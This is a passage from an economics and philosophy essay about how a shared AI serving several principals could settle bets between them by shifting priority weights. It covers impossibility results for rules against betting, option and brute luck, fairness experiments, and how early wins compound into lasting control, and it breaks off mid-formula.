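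Belief-neutral tests can also apply to decision rules, which are closer to what principals choose when they agree on an AI's policy. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) uses them to compare voting rules. For example, some voters may want to amend a constitution while others don't, and each side may believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Both sides will gladly adopt a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the rule is good.

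Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, tries to replace the incomplete belief-neutral ranking with a complete one. The planner in this model adds up people's utilities and worries that all of their beliefs may be somewhat wrong. The planner scores a policy *f* by imagining an opponent who chooses the true probabilities to make the policy do badly, but who pays a penalty for straying from the beliefs that the planner finds plausible:

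$$V(f) = \min_p \left\{ E_p[u_0(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \right\}$$

Here $u_0$ is the weighted sum of utilities, $Q$ is the set of plausible beliefs, and $R$ measures how far the opponent's probabilities *p* are from a plausible belief *q*. A smaller λ reduces the opponent's penalty for choosing probabilities far from the plausible beliefs, which represents a more worried planner.

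Mudekereza proves that a worried planner adopts the belief of a single person rather than a compromise between the parties' beliefs. The planner chooses the plausible set that makes the best available policy score as high as possible. A larger set gives the opponent more options, so the planner narrows it to one belief, and a mixture never scores higher than the best of the beliefs that went into it. In the case of the poisonous pillow, this looks more like wishful thinking than caution. If the only options are to bet or not, and the planner is only mildly worried, it will adopt Wilson's belief because that belief implies a gain of about $85, and cut the pillow open.

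Mudekereza also considers a planner who must treat every mixture of people's beliefs as plausible, as Brunnermeier and colleagues do. Each policy's score then depends only on the individual beliefs. With the poisonous pillow, Stiglitz's belief would decide the matter, and the pillow would survive. In *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, a later version of the paper, Mudekereza says more cautiously that the planner adopts one person's belief "under several desiderata".

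A compromise is possible if people have sufficiently different tastes and each considers a range of beliefs plausible. If Alice would accept any chance of red from 50% to 95%, and Bob any chance from 5% to 50%, a planner can use 50%, the only number both accept. Mudekereza shows that under certain conditions, such an overlap produces a weighted average of people's best guesses.

But *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) shows that people can share a range of beliefs and still agree for conflicting reasons. Suppose that Alice and Bob both consider any chance of red from 10% to 90% plausible, and that half a cake is again worth 20. Alice won't object to the wager because red may be very likely, and Bob won't object because it may be very unlikely. Neither firmly prefers the even split, so a planner who treats the absence of objections as agreement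 will allow the wager. Yet no single probability of red in their shared range would make both of them better off.

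## Whether a rule against bets can be applied consistently

Each of these tests judges a deal as a package, so somebody has to decide what goes into the package. Crès and Tvede show that this causes trouble for any rule that forbids some of the trades people want to make. They imagine a regulator who knows what everyone wants and believes but has no other information about the facts. They ask the regulator to meet three conditions:

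- Allow any trade that everyone involved wants, if they all hold the same belief.
- If several unrelated trades are each acceptable and each is among people who hold the same belief, allow them when somebody submits them together.
- If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, allow either of them alone.

Crès and Tvede prove that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade that everyone involved wants, including bets. The conditions themselves sound harmless. People who agree about the facts can't be betting on a disagreement, and neither combining two applications nor separating them again creates a bet.

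### Four people and two ways to pair them

The example adds two people to the story of Ann and Bill, who bet a dollar each on the price of oil. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive but only 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal is in the opposite position. Unlike Ann and Bill, Cai and Djal dislike risk, because their utility is the logarithm of their money, which falls steeply as their money approaches zero.

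| | Believed chance of expensive oil | Money before (expensive, cheap) | Change (expensive, cheap) | Money after (expensive, cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | $1, $1 | +$1, −$1 | $2, $0 |
| Bill | 1/3 | $1, $1 | −$1, +$1 | $0, $2 |
| Cai | 2/3 | $2, $0.10 | −$1, +$1 | $1, $1.10 |
| Djal | 1/3 | $0.10, $2 | +$1, −$1 | $1.10, $1 |

Suppose Cai agrees to pay Ann a dollar if oil is expensive, and Ann agrees to pay Cai a dollar if it is cheap. Both think the chance of expensive oil is 2/3, so Ann expects to gain 33 cents. Cai expects to lose 33 cents but no longer risks being left with 10 cents. To Cai, the old position was worth a certain 74 cents, and the new one is worth a certain $1.03. This is ordinary insurance, with Ann as the insurer. Bill and Djal, who also agree with each other about oil, can make the mirror-image trade.

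The regulator has to allow each trade, and then both together. The table would look the same if Ann had traded with Bill, and Cai with Djal, so the four-person exchange is also an insurance deal between Cai and Djal plus a pure bet between Ann and Bill. If Cai and Djal drop out, the regulator has to allow the remaining bet.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with any trade that its parties want, however speculative, and gives each party an imaginary partner who holds the same belief and has almost no money in the situations where that party would pay out. The partner needs money in those situations enough to accept very bad terms, so each party and their partner will want to trade. The regulator has to allow each pair's trade, since both members hold the same belief, and then all these trades together. The original parties' gains and losses cancel out among themselves, as do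 the partners', so the combined trades amount to the original trade plus a separate trade among the partners. Without the partners, only the original trade remains. Crès and Tvede show that the result still holds if the regulator considers only trades at market prices, with each person buying what suits them best.

### Which condition to give up

Anyone who wants to restrict bets has to reject at least one condition. Crès and Tvede work out which ones the proposed tests violate:

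| Rule | Allows trades between people who agree | Allows such trades side by side | Allows a trade after an unrelated one is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting test | yes | no | yes |
| Unanimity test | yes | no | yes |
| Belief-neutral sum, using mixtures of the parties' beliefs | yes | no | no |
| Belief-neutral sum, using beliefs unrelated to the parties' | no | no | no |
| Allow everything the parties want | yes | yes | yes |

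A planner who judges trades by beliefs unrelated to the parties' own may forbid a trade between two people who agree. Crès and Tvede think this makes sense only if the planner knows something the parties don't. A shared AI might know such a thing, but it could then tell them what it knows and see whether they still want the trade.

The belief-neutral sum test may also accept a trade as part of a package but reject it alone. In one of Crès and Tvede's examples, a trade between two people lowers their total utility by 1 whatever happens, and an unrelated trade between two others raises theirs by 2. The test accepts the package because total utility rises by 1, but it rejects the first trade by itself. This seems undesirable, because it lets people get a wasteful bet approved by attaching it to a good enough deal.

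All the tests violate the remaining condition, which concerns setting trades side by side. The no-betting test allows Ann's trade with Cai and Bill's trade with Djal separately but rejects the two together, because no shared belief lets both Ann and Bill gain. Cai gains at any chance below about 78% and Djal at any chance above about 22%, so both gain at any chance in between.

Crès and Tvede accept that this condition is the contentious one, and they offer an argument against it. Two people can each take or refuse a pink pill. One choice will save whoever makes it and the other will kill them, but the two disagree about which is which. If one of them comes to the regulator with a plan, the regulator can only wait and see what happens, but if both come with opposite plans, it knows that one of them will die.

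They answer with Pascal's wager, the argument that any real chance of God's existence makes religious observance worthwhile. Some people are observant and others aren't, and no single probability that God exists would justify both ways of life. A state that could step in whenever people acted on contradictory beliefs could interfere almost anywhere. The rule also has a practical problem, because if a thousand pairs like Ann and Cai wanted insurance, a single pair like Bill and Djal could block the whole package. An AI with a million users would nearly always have a pair like that among them.

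These are good reasons not to apply the tests to people whose affairs are separate. Neither person in the pill example gains at the other's expense, and the same is true of the believer and the unbeliever. If an AI serves a million households that share nothing but the software, it makes sense to judge its policy household by household.

The case is different when all four traders can deal with each other. Ann's trade with Cai is useful if Cai can't trade with anyone else, because Ann takes on a risk that Cai can't easily bear. Once Djal is available, Cai and Djal can insure each other and reach exactly the outcomes shown for them in the table. Ann and Bill then add only a bet. Combining the trades therefore changes the alternatives, even if everyone ends up with the same money. A regulator can consistently allow the two trades when the pairs can't reach each other and object when they can.

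Crès and Tvede would object that this makes the verdict depend on how people arrange their trades. A regulator who looked at one trade at a time would let Ann trade with Cai and Bill with Djal, but would stop Ann from trading with Bill, although all four could end up with the same money either way. People would waste time looking for partners who let them get around the rule. To prevent this, Crès and Tvede also require that, in a series of trades, the verdict on each trade depend only on what everyone has just before and just after it. The only rule that meets all their conditions is again to allow every trade.

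This is a serious problem in a market, where a regulator may not know who else Cai could have dealt with. An AI that draws up one policy for all four people can handle it better, because it knows about Djal when it considers using Ann as Cai's insurer.

### A bet inside a joint project

An AI's policy also combines many decisions that affect the same people. The condition about dropping an unrelated trade covers only trades among separate groups, so a test can meet that condition and still approve a bet between two people because of something else the AI does for them.

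Suppose Alice and Bob live in the same building, and their robot can repair the roof as well as hand out the cake. The repair is worth 15 to each of them, on top of 20 for half a cake or 30 for a whole one. The proposed policy is to repair the roof and give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. The winner gets 45 and the loser gets 15. If they both assign probability *p* to the cake being red, Alice expects 15 + 30*p* and Bob expects 15 + 30(1 − *p*).

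| Alternative | Worth to each | Shared chance of red needed to justify the policy | No-betting test | Total utility, policy and alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, even split | 20 | between 1/6 and 5/6 | passes | 60 and 40 |
| Repair, coin toss for the cake | 30 | above 1/2 and below 1/2 | fails | 60 and 60 |
| Repair, even split | 35 | above 2/3 and below 1/3 | fails | 60 and 70 |

The policy in every row combines the roof repair with the bet. It easily passes when compared with leaving the roof alone and splitting the cake, but fails when compared with repairing the roof and splitting the cake, because then the only difference is the bet. Someone who judged the two parts separately would approve only the repair, but would approve both if they judged the whole policy against a world without the repair.

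When the alternative is no repair and an even split, the wager passes the no-betting test if the repair is worth more than 5 to each person, so it doesn't have to be worth 15. This is because the wager lowers each person's payoff by 5 on average if red and green are equally likely. The unanimity test of Gayer and colleagues is harder to pass. Under Bob's belief, Alice can expect only 18 from the policy, less than the 20 she would get from half a cake and no repair, so the policy fails. It would pass if the repair were worth more than 17 to each. If the repair were worth more than 20, even the loser would be better off than under the alternative. The more useful an AI is, the larger the bets its policy can contain without failing a comparison with life before the AI.

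### What to compare a policy with

In financial markets, a proposed deal can usually be compared with what each side already owns. Gilboa and colleagues imagine requiring companies that propose a merger or an asset swap to show a regulator the possible outcomes, what each side has now, what would change hands, and one belief under which nobody loses. What companies own is mostly a matter of record, but Alice and Bob have no such record for their robot's time because they haven't yet agreed who is entitled to it. Whoever chooses the baseline for their deal may therefore also determine whether the rule allows it.

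The Pareto version of the belief-neutral test avoids this choice by comparing a policy with everything that is feasible. This would reveal the bet inside the repair policy if the robot can use lotteries. But Crès and Tvede point out in a 2016 version of their paper that spare resources can change the result. If Ann and Bill disliked risk a little, their riskless dollars would be efficient under the test and their bet would be inefficient. If there were also a spare cent that neither arrangement gave to anyone, both would be inefficient, because someone could have had it. Brunnermeier and colleagues tell the planner to avoid inefficient arrangements, but that advice no longer helps the planner choose between these two. The same problem would arise for a real AI, which will almost always leave a small amount of possible help unused.

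The principals' fallbacks matter when they decide whether to share a robot, but those fallbacks are a poor baseline for identifying bets, because everything useful the robot does is then counted as a benefit of the bet. The current policy is a better baseline if both principals knowingly agreed to it, though it may already contain bets that neither noticed.

The baseline an AI could best defend keeps the work the same and changes only who benefits. For Alice and Bob, this means repairing the roof and dividing the whole cake the same way whatever its colour. Comparing a plan with this baseline isolates the bet, and nobody has to give up the repair.

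They may object that an even split is only one way of dividing a cake. Suppose that Alice could get 36 on her own and Bob could get 20. She would refuse the even split, which gives her 35. But the robot could give her the whole cake with a 20% chance and otherwise cut it in half, whatever its colour. Counting the repair, this is worth 37 to her and 31 to him, so both would accept. The wager fails against this plan too, since it would need a shared chance of red above 73% and below 47%. In fact, it fails against every plan that repairs the roof and hands out the whole cake without regard to colour. Any such plan is worth at least 60 to the two of them together, and the policy with the wager is worth exactly 60. They can disagree about fair shares and still get the same verdict on the bet. (This relies on half a cake being worth at least half as much as a whole one.)

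The baseline is harder to construct when the disputed fact affects the work, as the weather does for the robot that divides its weekends between Alice's garden and Bob's kitchen. If the baseline were a robot that ignored the weather and dug in the rain, the policy's gains from sensible scheduling could hide a bet on a dry summer. A better baseline would keep the scheduling but even out the benefits over the year. Such a baseline isn't always possible. Abigail and Bart's investment pays only one of them in each of the situations they expect, so unless they can compensate each other afterwards, nobody can remove the bet without giving up the investment.

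There may also be no colour-blind plan that both principals would accept. If Alice and Bob could each get 36 on their own, they would need at least 72 between them, but repairing the roof and splitting the cake yields only 70. Both would still be attracted to the policy with the wager, although it would leave them with less in total than they would have had on their own.

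## Whether the winner was right or lucky

If Alice and Bob take the wager, one will soon have a whole cake and the other none. The winner will probably defend this by saying "I was right about the colour," but they may have judged the evidence better, had evidence the loser never saw, or judged badly and been lucky.

### Judgment, access and chance

Suppose a bakery sends the robot a cake every day, and each cake has a 60% chance of being red, independently of the others. Alice puts the chance of red at 60% and Bob puts it at 40%, so Alice is exactly right. On any one day there is still a 40% chance that the cake is green, which raises Bob's priority weight relative to hers. After 11 cakes, Bob is ahead if at least six were green. The probability of this is

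$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{11-k} \approx 0.2465$$

or about 25%. It is still about 15% after 25 cakes, and it takes roughly 65 cakes to bring it down to 5%. If the true chance of red were 40%, Bob would be right and Alice would be ahead after 11 cakes just as often. So Alice and Bob can agree that, if one of them has the correct figure, the other will be ahead about a quarter of the time.

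Real observations are often less informative than this because they aren't independent. If the baker picks one colour for all 11 days, the cakes amount to a single draw, and Bob is ahead 40% of the time.

The rule for shifting priorities doesn't overreact when people's confidence is reasonable. An observer who starts out thinking that Alice's and Bob's figures are equally likely to be correct should give Bob a 60% chance of being right after seeing one more green cake than red. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, Bob's share of the priority weight would also be 60%. When Bob is ahead by luck after 11 cakes, his lead is only one cake about three-fifths of the time, so his advantage is usually modest.

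Overconfidence makes luck matter much more. Suppose the true chance of red is still 60%, but Alice says 90% and Bob says 10%, as in the original story. Bob is as likely as before to be ahead after 11 cakes, but a lead of one cake now gives him 90% of the priority. The weights move further only because the two disagree more sharply, even though the evidence is no better.

In this case neither of them should have bet on even one cake. With a 60% chance of red, the wager is worth 18 to Alice and 12 to Bob on average, while an even split would have given each of them 20. Alice's forecast was closer to the truth, but the bet was a mistake for her too, even if the cake turns out to be red and she gets 30.

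A longer record helps to distinguish accuracy from luck, but it can't show whether the accuracy comes from good judgment or inside information. If Bob has a cousin at the bakery, he will be right about nearly every cake, and his record will look like a brilliant forecaster's. To find out whether his judgment is better than Alice's, someone would have to give her the cousin's information too and see whether Bob still did better.

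Good judgment also depends partly on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* distinguishes luck in how actions turn out from luck in people's circumstances and in the kind of people they are. Someone may decide more wisely because they have plenty of time to think, and may have that time only by accident. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that if we set aside everything affected by luck, what remains of life shrinks "to an extensionless point". A standard that strict would leave nobody responsible for anything. But it would be odd to credit a large company with better judgment than a household when the company's advantage is a research department.

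### Whether a chosen gamble should stand

Alice can defend her win without claiming special insight, by pointing out that Bob chose to bet. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave this defence its standard form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when it carries a risk the person should have anticipated and could have declined. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has good option luck, and someone who goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck.

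Dworkin thought it would be unjust for the state to tax lucky gamblers to compensate unlucky ones. People who play safe give up the chance of a big gain, and people who want that chance have to risk a loss. If Bob could take half of Alice's cake after losing, he would have had a chance at a whole cake without risking his half. Dworkin extended the argument to insurance. If Bob could have insured himself against some misfortune and decided not to, he is worse off afterwards partly because he gambled. Bob could have insured himself against losing the cake wager just by asking for an even split.

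A bet that an AI has written into a policy fits Dworkin's definition less well. Bob can't have gambled deliberately on a clause he never noticed, although a clear warning might mean that he should have anticipated the risk. He may also have found it hard to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must choose between a 75% chance of losing a crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. The choice hardly affects their prospects, so a ruined crop is mostly brute luck. If every shared AI on the market settled bets, choosing among them would be similar.

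False beliefs are harder to deal with, because a person may face a different risk from the one they chose. Bob thought he had a 10% chance of losing the cake wager. If red was really 60% likely, he had a 60% chance of losing, and he would have refused the bet if he had known. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) lists false belief alongside coercion as something that can make a choice involuntary and so less able to legitimate the result. It also questions the natural assumption that this depends only on what the person was aware of and intended.

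If any false belief could cancel a bet, almost no bet would stand, because gamblers rarely know the exact odds. Dworkin's definition suggests asking what Bob should have anticipated. If he knew that Alice was 90% sure of the opposite colour, he had good reason to think he might be wrong. He would have a much better complaint if he had no way to find out, or if Alice knew the colour and kept quiet.

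The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a related example in which two people can each cooperate or exploit the other. One cooperates, knowing the risk, because she doesn't want to exploit anyone, and the other takes advantage of her. Her loss fits the definition of option luck, but it still seems unjust. A principal who hides a fact and lets a trusting partner bet against it takes advantage of that partner in a similar way.

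By this reasoning, the more accurate bettor has the weaker complaint about losing. Suppose Alice correctly puts the chance of red at 60%, bets a dollar on it against Bob, and loses. She ran exactly the risk she accepted. If Bob loses instead, he thought he was accepting a 40% risk but actually ran a 60% one. Someone who cares whether people chose their risks will therefore have more sympathy for Bob's loss than for Alice's. But the AI's rule tends over time to shift priority from Bob to Alice.

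### Equal chances or equal results

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck rather than responsible choices, but they disagree about gambles. Shlomi Segall treats inequalities from option luck as no less unjust than those from brute luck. A gambler chose to play but isn't responsible for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can accept this and still want bets to stand, because letting people gamble may make them better off overall, or because nobody who agreed to a bet has a legitimate grievance.

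Marc Fleurbaey would help the loser only when the loser ends up very badly off. His example is a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is seriously hurt in an accident. Fleurbaey thinks justice requires others to help him. Dworkin's supporters reply that helping would be charity, not a requirement of justice, since it is unfair to make others pay for a risk the motorcyclist preferred to take.

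Peter Vallentyne thinks justice requires people to have equally good prospects at the start. A society can achieve this by leaving bets alone, or by taxing all the winners to compensate all the losers, as long as it announces the rule beforehand. It must tax the winners only if doing so makes people's initial opportunities more valuable, which might happen if they strongly dislike risk.

Vallentyne's test gives opposite answers about the cake, depending on whose beliefs we use to value the opportunities. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each have an opportunity worth 27 with the wager and 20 without it, so the robot should let the wager stand. If we apply any single belief to both of them, the wager is worth an average of only 15 per person, so the robot should even out the outcome. Their prospects would also be unequal unless red and green were equally likely. If red has a 60% chance,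 the wager is worth 50% more to Alice than to Bob.

Vallentyne judges fairness ex ante, by the prospects people had beforehand. In an ordinary lottery, everyone can agree on what those prospects were. When people bet because they disagree, a defender of ex ante fairness has to explain whose beliefs determine the prospects. If each person's own beliefs do, a confidence trick can count as fair, because the victim usually thinks their prospects are excellent.

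An ex post view of fairness looks at how people end up, so it doesn't require anyone to measure prospects. However, a strict version would also object to tossing a fair coin for something indivisible. Supporters of the ex post view can answer with the philosopher Brian Barry's example of a society that assigns each baby to a caste by a fair lottery. Everyone begins with the same prospects, but the lottery hardly makes the castes just. The example counts more against a bet over lasting control of an AI than against a bet over one cake.

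### What people let stand in experiments

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) ran what they believed was the first experiment on fairness in risk-taking. Participants chose between a safe payment and a gamble, then they and impartial spectators decided how to divide the earnings. Many cared only about whether people had started with the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequality from different luck and inequality from different choices. Changing the size of the safe payment made the gamble more or less attractive but did not affect how much people redistributed.

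Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, used a similar design and worked out how common each attitude was. They asked 719 people online to choose between 100 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid either 300 tokens or nothing. As spectators, 353 students in Cologne then divided the total earnings of pairs of these participants. A computer settled the gamble in one version, while in another the gambler's payoff depended on whether a partner shared 600 tokens equally or kept them all.

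| Type of spectator | What they did | Share when a computer settled the gamble | Share when a partner settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | left earnings as they were | 27.6% | 16.2% |
| Choice egalitarian | equalised only between people who had made the same choice | 37.1% | 18.0% |
| Insurer | equalised only when someone had ended up with nothing | 17.2% | 31.6% |
| Egalitarian | always equalised | 14.7% | 20.5% |
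| Other | followed no clear pattern | 3.4% | 13.7% |

If two people both gambled and only one won, every type of spectator except the libertarians and the unclassified group would equalise their earnings. These types made up 69% of spectators in the computer version and about 70% in the partner version. Overall, spectators left less inequality when a partner had settled the gamble, which suggests they thought someone let down by another person deserved more help than someone who was simply unlucky.

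The gamblers in this experiment weren't betting against each other, whereas Alice and Bob back opposite colours. A choice egalitarian might see those as different choices and leave the loser with nothing. So the experiment doesn't show that most people would undo the cake wager.

Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018) found in *Choice and personal responsibility* that even a meaningless choice of colour can affect people's judgement. They had 422 Norwegian students unscramble sentences for half an hour, then paid each of them either 800 kroner or nothing by lottery, using an urn with equal numbers of yellow and green balls. Each student also acted as a spectator for one lucky and one unlucky student, and could transfer any amount between them.

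When the urn alone had decided who was paid, 63% of spectators equalised the earnings. When the students had first picked which colour would pay, only 42% did, although picking a colour couldn't change anyone's chances. In a third version, the students chose between the lottery and a fixed payment of just 25 kroner, which left them little real choice, and 47% of spectators equalised. Both effects also appeared in a much larger online experiment with the general population, and the researchers found evidence that neither a cognitive bias nor snap judgement explained them.

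People may accept Bob's loss partly because he "chose green", even if his choice gave him no better chance of winning. They may also hold him responsible for accepting a shared AI when his only alternative was far worse. These reactions help predict how much sympathy a losing principal will get. They are poor evidence of what the principal deserves, unless choosing can make someone responsible for an outcome they had no reasonable way to avoid.

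In an earlier draft of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues (2016) note that philosophers commonly also require an autonomous choice to be fully informed. Their experiment didn't vary what the students knew. The closest evidence comes from Bortolotti and colleagues, who asked gamblers to guess how many of four partners would share the money. Spectators knew these guesses, but redistributed about as much whether the gamblers had been optimistic or pessimistic. However, a gambler who guessed that three of the four would share may have been right and been paired with the one who didn't. Spectators also compared only people who had made the same guess, so they never compared a winner who had guessed correctly with a loser who had guessed wrong.

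In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022), spectators divided earnings in situations where luck might have made the better performer lose. Their decisions followed the likelihood of this more closely when the researchers told them what it was than when they had to work it out themselves. Alice and Bob might therefore judge an early lead differently if they knew that the less accurate forecaster would be ahead after 11 cakes about a quarter of the time.

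### Why being right should bring more influence

Critch told Filan that a policy of settling bets is unfair to people who joined with misconceptions. The main reply is that rewarding accuracy encourages people to find things out. Critch agreed that the stock market "rewards effort that makes people and institutions better at prediction", but he complained that it heaps resources on those people and leaves out anyone without a powerful institution to help them. Filan pointed out that someone who knows little about companies can still do reasonably well by buying a share of the whole market. Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way. But a shared AI that settles a bet on every observation may leave people who know little without an option as safe as buying the whole market.

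The argument from incentives is weak when the fact is useful only for the bet. Suppose Alice could secretly find out the cake's colour before signing. She would agree to the wager if the cake was red and insist on an even split if it was green. Given her original belief, this would be worth 29 to her (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20), compared with 27 for betting without looking. She would therefore go to some trouble to learn the colour, even though knowing it wouldn't make the cake any better. As with the secret weather forecast in Stiglitz's umbrella example, her gain would come mainly from someone else's loss.

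When a fact matters to the AI's work, Alice already has a reason to get it right. If she is wrong about what helps her garden, the robot will act on her mistake and tend the garden badly, even if her priority weight never changes.

There are other ways to reward people for finding things out, such as the sale of information that Critch proposed. Alice would then profit from telling Bob what she knows, rather than from keeping it from him until he has signed the bet.

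None of this explains why a correct prediction should make someone's wishes count for more. Critch calls this feature of his result "a little counterintuitive". It makes sense to rely more on Alice's forecasts if she keeps predicting well, but the AI also has to put more effort into giving her what she wants.

A person's wishes sometimes seem to deserve more attention because the person was right. If Alice wants flood barriers and Bob wants a tennis court, a rising river is a good reason to build the barriers. But an AI that gave Alice's and Bob's wishes fixed weights would also build them, because the flood makes barriers more useful to Alice. Shifting priority to Alice would also lead the AI to favour her in later decisions unrelated to water, as a further reward for predicting the flood when Bob hadn't.

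Someone might answer that people who understand the world well are also more likely to know what is worth wanting. Critch mentions that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. He suggests that if someone's mind worked roughly like his rule, with several outlooks that each combined beliefs and wishes, a shift towards one of them might feel like discovering a moral truth. That may explain why it can seem natural to link influence to prediction, but it doesn't justify doing so. If Bob's wishes do rest on a factual mistake, the AI can tell him about it and ask what he wants now.

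The remaining justification is that Bob agreed to the bargain. If he understood its terms, he can't fairly go back on it just because the cake turned out to be red, even if Alice was only lucky.

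## How early wins turn into lasting control

Bob's bargain also affects decisions after the cake, because the AI never resets the weights to their starting values after it settles a bet. Whoever loses has less influence over everything that follows. Critch told Filan that the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down and down", because the AI settles another small bet at every step.

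### A run of cakes

After *t* observations, $o_1$ to $o_t$, the ratio of Alice's priority weight to Bob's is

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} \times \frac{P_A(o_1)}{P_B(o_1)} \times \frac{P_A(o_2 \mid o_1)}{P_B(o_2 \mid o_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P_A(o_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})}{P_B(o_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})}$$

The first fraction is the ratio of their starting weights. Each of the others is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability Alice assigned to an observation, given everything before it, divided by the probability Bob assigned to it.

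In the daily cake example, suppose Alice puts the chance of red at 60% and Bob puts it at 40%. They value each day's cake separately, and neither ever changes their estimate. They start with equal weights. Every red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every green one divides it by 1.5. Her relative weight therefore depends only on her lead, which is the number of red cakes so far minus the number of green ones.

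The robot gives Alice a whole cake when her weight is more than twice Bob's. After one red cake, her weight is 1.5 times his, so the robot still cuts the cake in half. Once there have been two more red cakes than green, the ratio is 2.25, and she gets all of the cake that put her two ahead. When she is three ahead, the ratio is about 3.4. If the next cake is green, Bob's colour, the ratio only drops to 2.25, so Alice gets that whole cake too.

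This disagreement is too mild to justify a bet on a single cake, but it easily justifies betting over a long run. Alice is about 97% sure that she will be at least two ahead on day 100, so she expects 29.4 from that day's cake, and Bob expects the same for himself. If Alice's figure is correct, her lead by then will average 20, and a lead of 20 makes her weight more than 3,000 times Bob's.

### When both are equally wrong

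Now suppose that red and green are equally likely. Alice's figure is ten points too high and Bob's is ten points too low, so they are equally inaccurate. Each day, Alice's lead is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. This is a random walk, and the lead's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of days.

After 1,000 cakes, the standard deviation of the lead is about 32, and a lead of 32 makes one person's weight about 430,000 (1.5^32) times the other's. Chance alone produces a ratio at least that large in roughly a third of all runs, and a ratio of at least 7,500 in half of them. An AI that made one such observation every second would make 1,000 in about 17 minutes.

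The robot shares the thousandth cake only if the two people are exactly level, and the probability of that is less than 3%. The lead can change hands but tends not to. In about two runs out of five, the same person is ahead at least 90% of the time. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, found the same pattern among equally accurate traders with opposed beliefs. Each trader's share of the wealth keeps swinging between almost none and almost all.

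Alice's and Bob's figures average 50%, which is exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that markets, by selecting the most accurate trader, lose any accuracy they could have gained from balancing opposite errors. Here, Alice and Bob are equally accurate, so the rule loses that benefit without selecting a more accurate person.

### How one slip can cancel a long record

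The grid experiment by Desai and colleagues shows a more sudden way to lose. Principal 1 was certain that every move would succeed, so the first move that went astray multiplied Principal 1's weight by zero. No number of earlier successes could have prevented this, and no later evidence could have reversed it. Principal 1 could see at once that the AI would never go to the goal Principal 1 wanted, while Principal 2 had a long period of false hope in the other run.

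Absolute certainty is therefore a terrible bargaining position under this rule. A designer could prevent accidental certainty, for instance by refusing to record any probability as exactly zero. But if one principal gives an event a one-in-a-million chance and the other gives it an even chance, the first will still lose almost everything if it happens.

### The same arithmetic in markets

A simple betting pool works the same way. Alice and Bob each have $50 and divide it between red and green according to their beliefs, so Alice puts $30 on red and Bob puts $20 on it. If the cake is red, they split the $100 in proportion to their bets on red, so Alice leaves with $60 and Bob with $40. The ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's has risen from 1 to 1.5, as has the ratio of their priority weights. Traders divide their money this way if they value wealth by its logarithm. Blume and Easley write, "The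 market is a Bayesian learner", because wealth moves between traders as probability moves between hypotheses.

Economists had long argued that markets drive out traders with bad beliefs. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2007) summarises Sandroni's 2000 result that, among equally patient traders, if one trader's forecasts converge on the truth, others keep a lasting share only if their forecasts do too. Blume and Easley showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine who survives, regardless of how much the traders dislike risk.

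Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Alice correctly believes that 60% of cakes are red, but the value she puts on a cake falls by 10% more than Bob's for each day of waiting. Her accuracy raises her weight relative to Bob's by about 8% a day on average, but her impatience lowers it by 10%, so Bob ends up with all the cakes. Similarly, a company that needs quick results could lose control of a shared AI to a more patient partner with worse forecasts.

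The result also needs *complete* markets, in which people can bet on every possible event. Without them, an overly optimistic trader who saves too much may come to dominate. Massari (2013), *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, disproves one of Blume and Easley's conditions for a trader's wealth to vanish with a counterexample. The cake example doesn't depend on that condition, because it follows directly from the law of large numbers.

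Recent work suggests that small differences in how people learn can decide which traders survive. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, measure each trader's *regret*, the shortfall in growth compared with the best fixed way of betting in hindsight. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant amount. Someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero can still lose everything to a rival whose average regret shrinks faster. But in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), less rational traders may persist, depending on how the types of trader affect one another and on the frictions each type faces.

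### Why the wins have to multiply

A defender of the rule can reply that compounding is how evidence adds up. Alice gives two red cakes in a row a probability of 0.36 and Bob gives them 0.16, so the pair favours Alice's view by 2.25 to 1. If the AI returned to equal weights after every cake, it would treat the pair as no more informative than one red cake. It would also never bet at these odds, because the ratio would never exceed 1.5. Alice and Bob would then get 20 a day for ever, although each expects nearly 30 a day in the long run if the wins multiply.

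This correctly describes what Alice and Bob want at the outset, but it is a weaker defence of the outcome. When both are equally wrong, the evidence doesn't favour either of them, however much of it accumulates.

The better reply is that sensible people don't hold on to 60% and 40% for a thousand days. Suppose Alice and Bob both allow that the true chance of red, *p*, could be anything between 0 and 1. Alice leans towards red, with a probability density of 2*p*, and Bob leans towards green, with a density of 2(1 − *p*). For the first cake, they give red chances of 2/3 and 1/3. Both then learn from what they see, and if they started with equal weights, the ratio works out as

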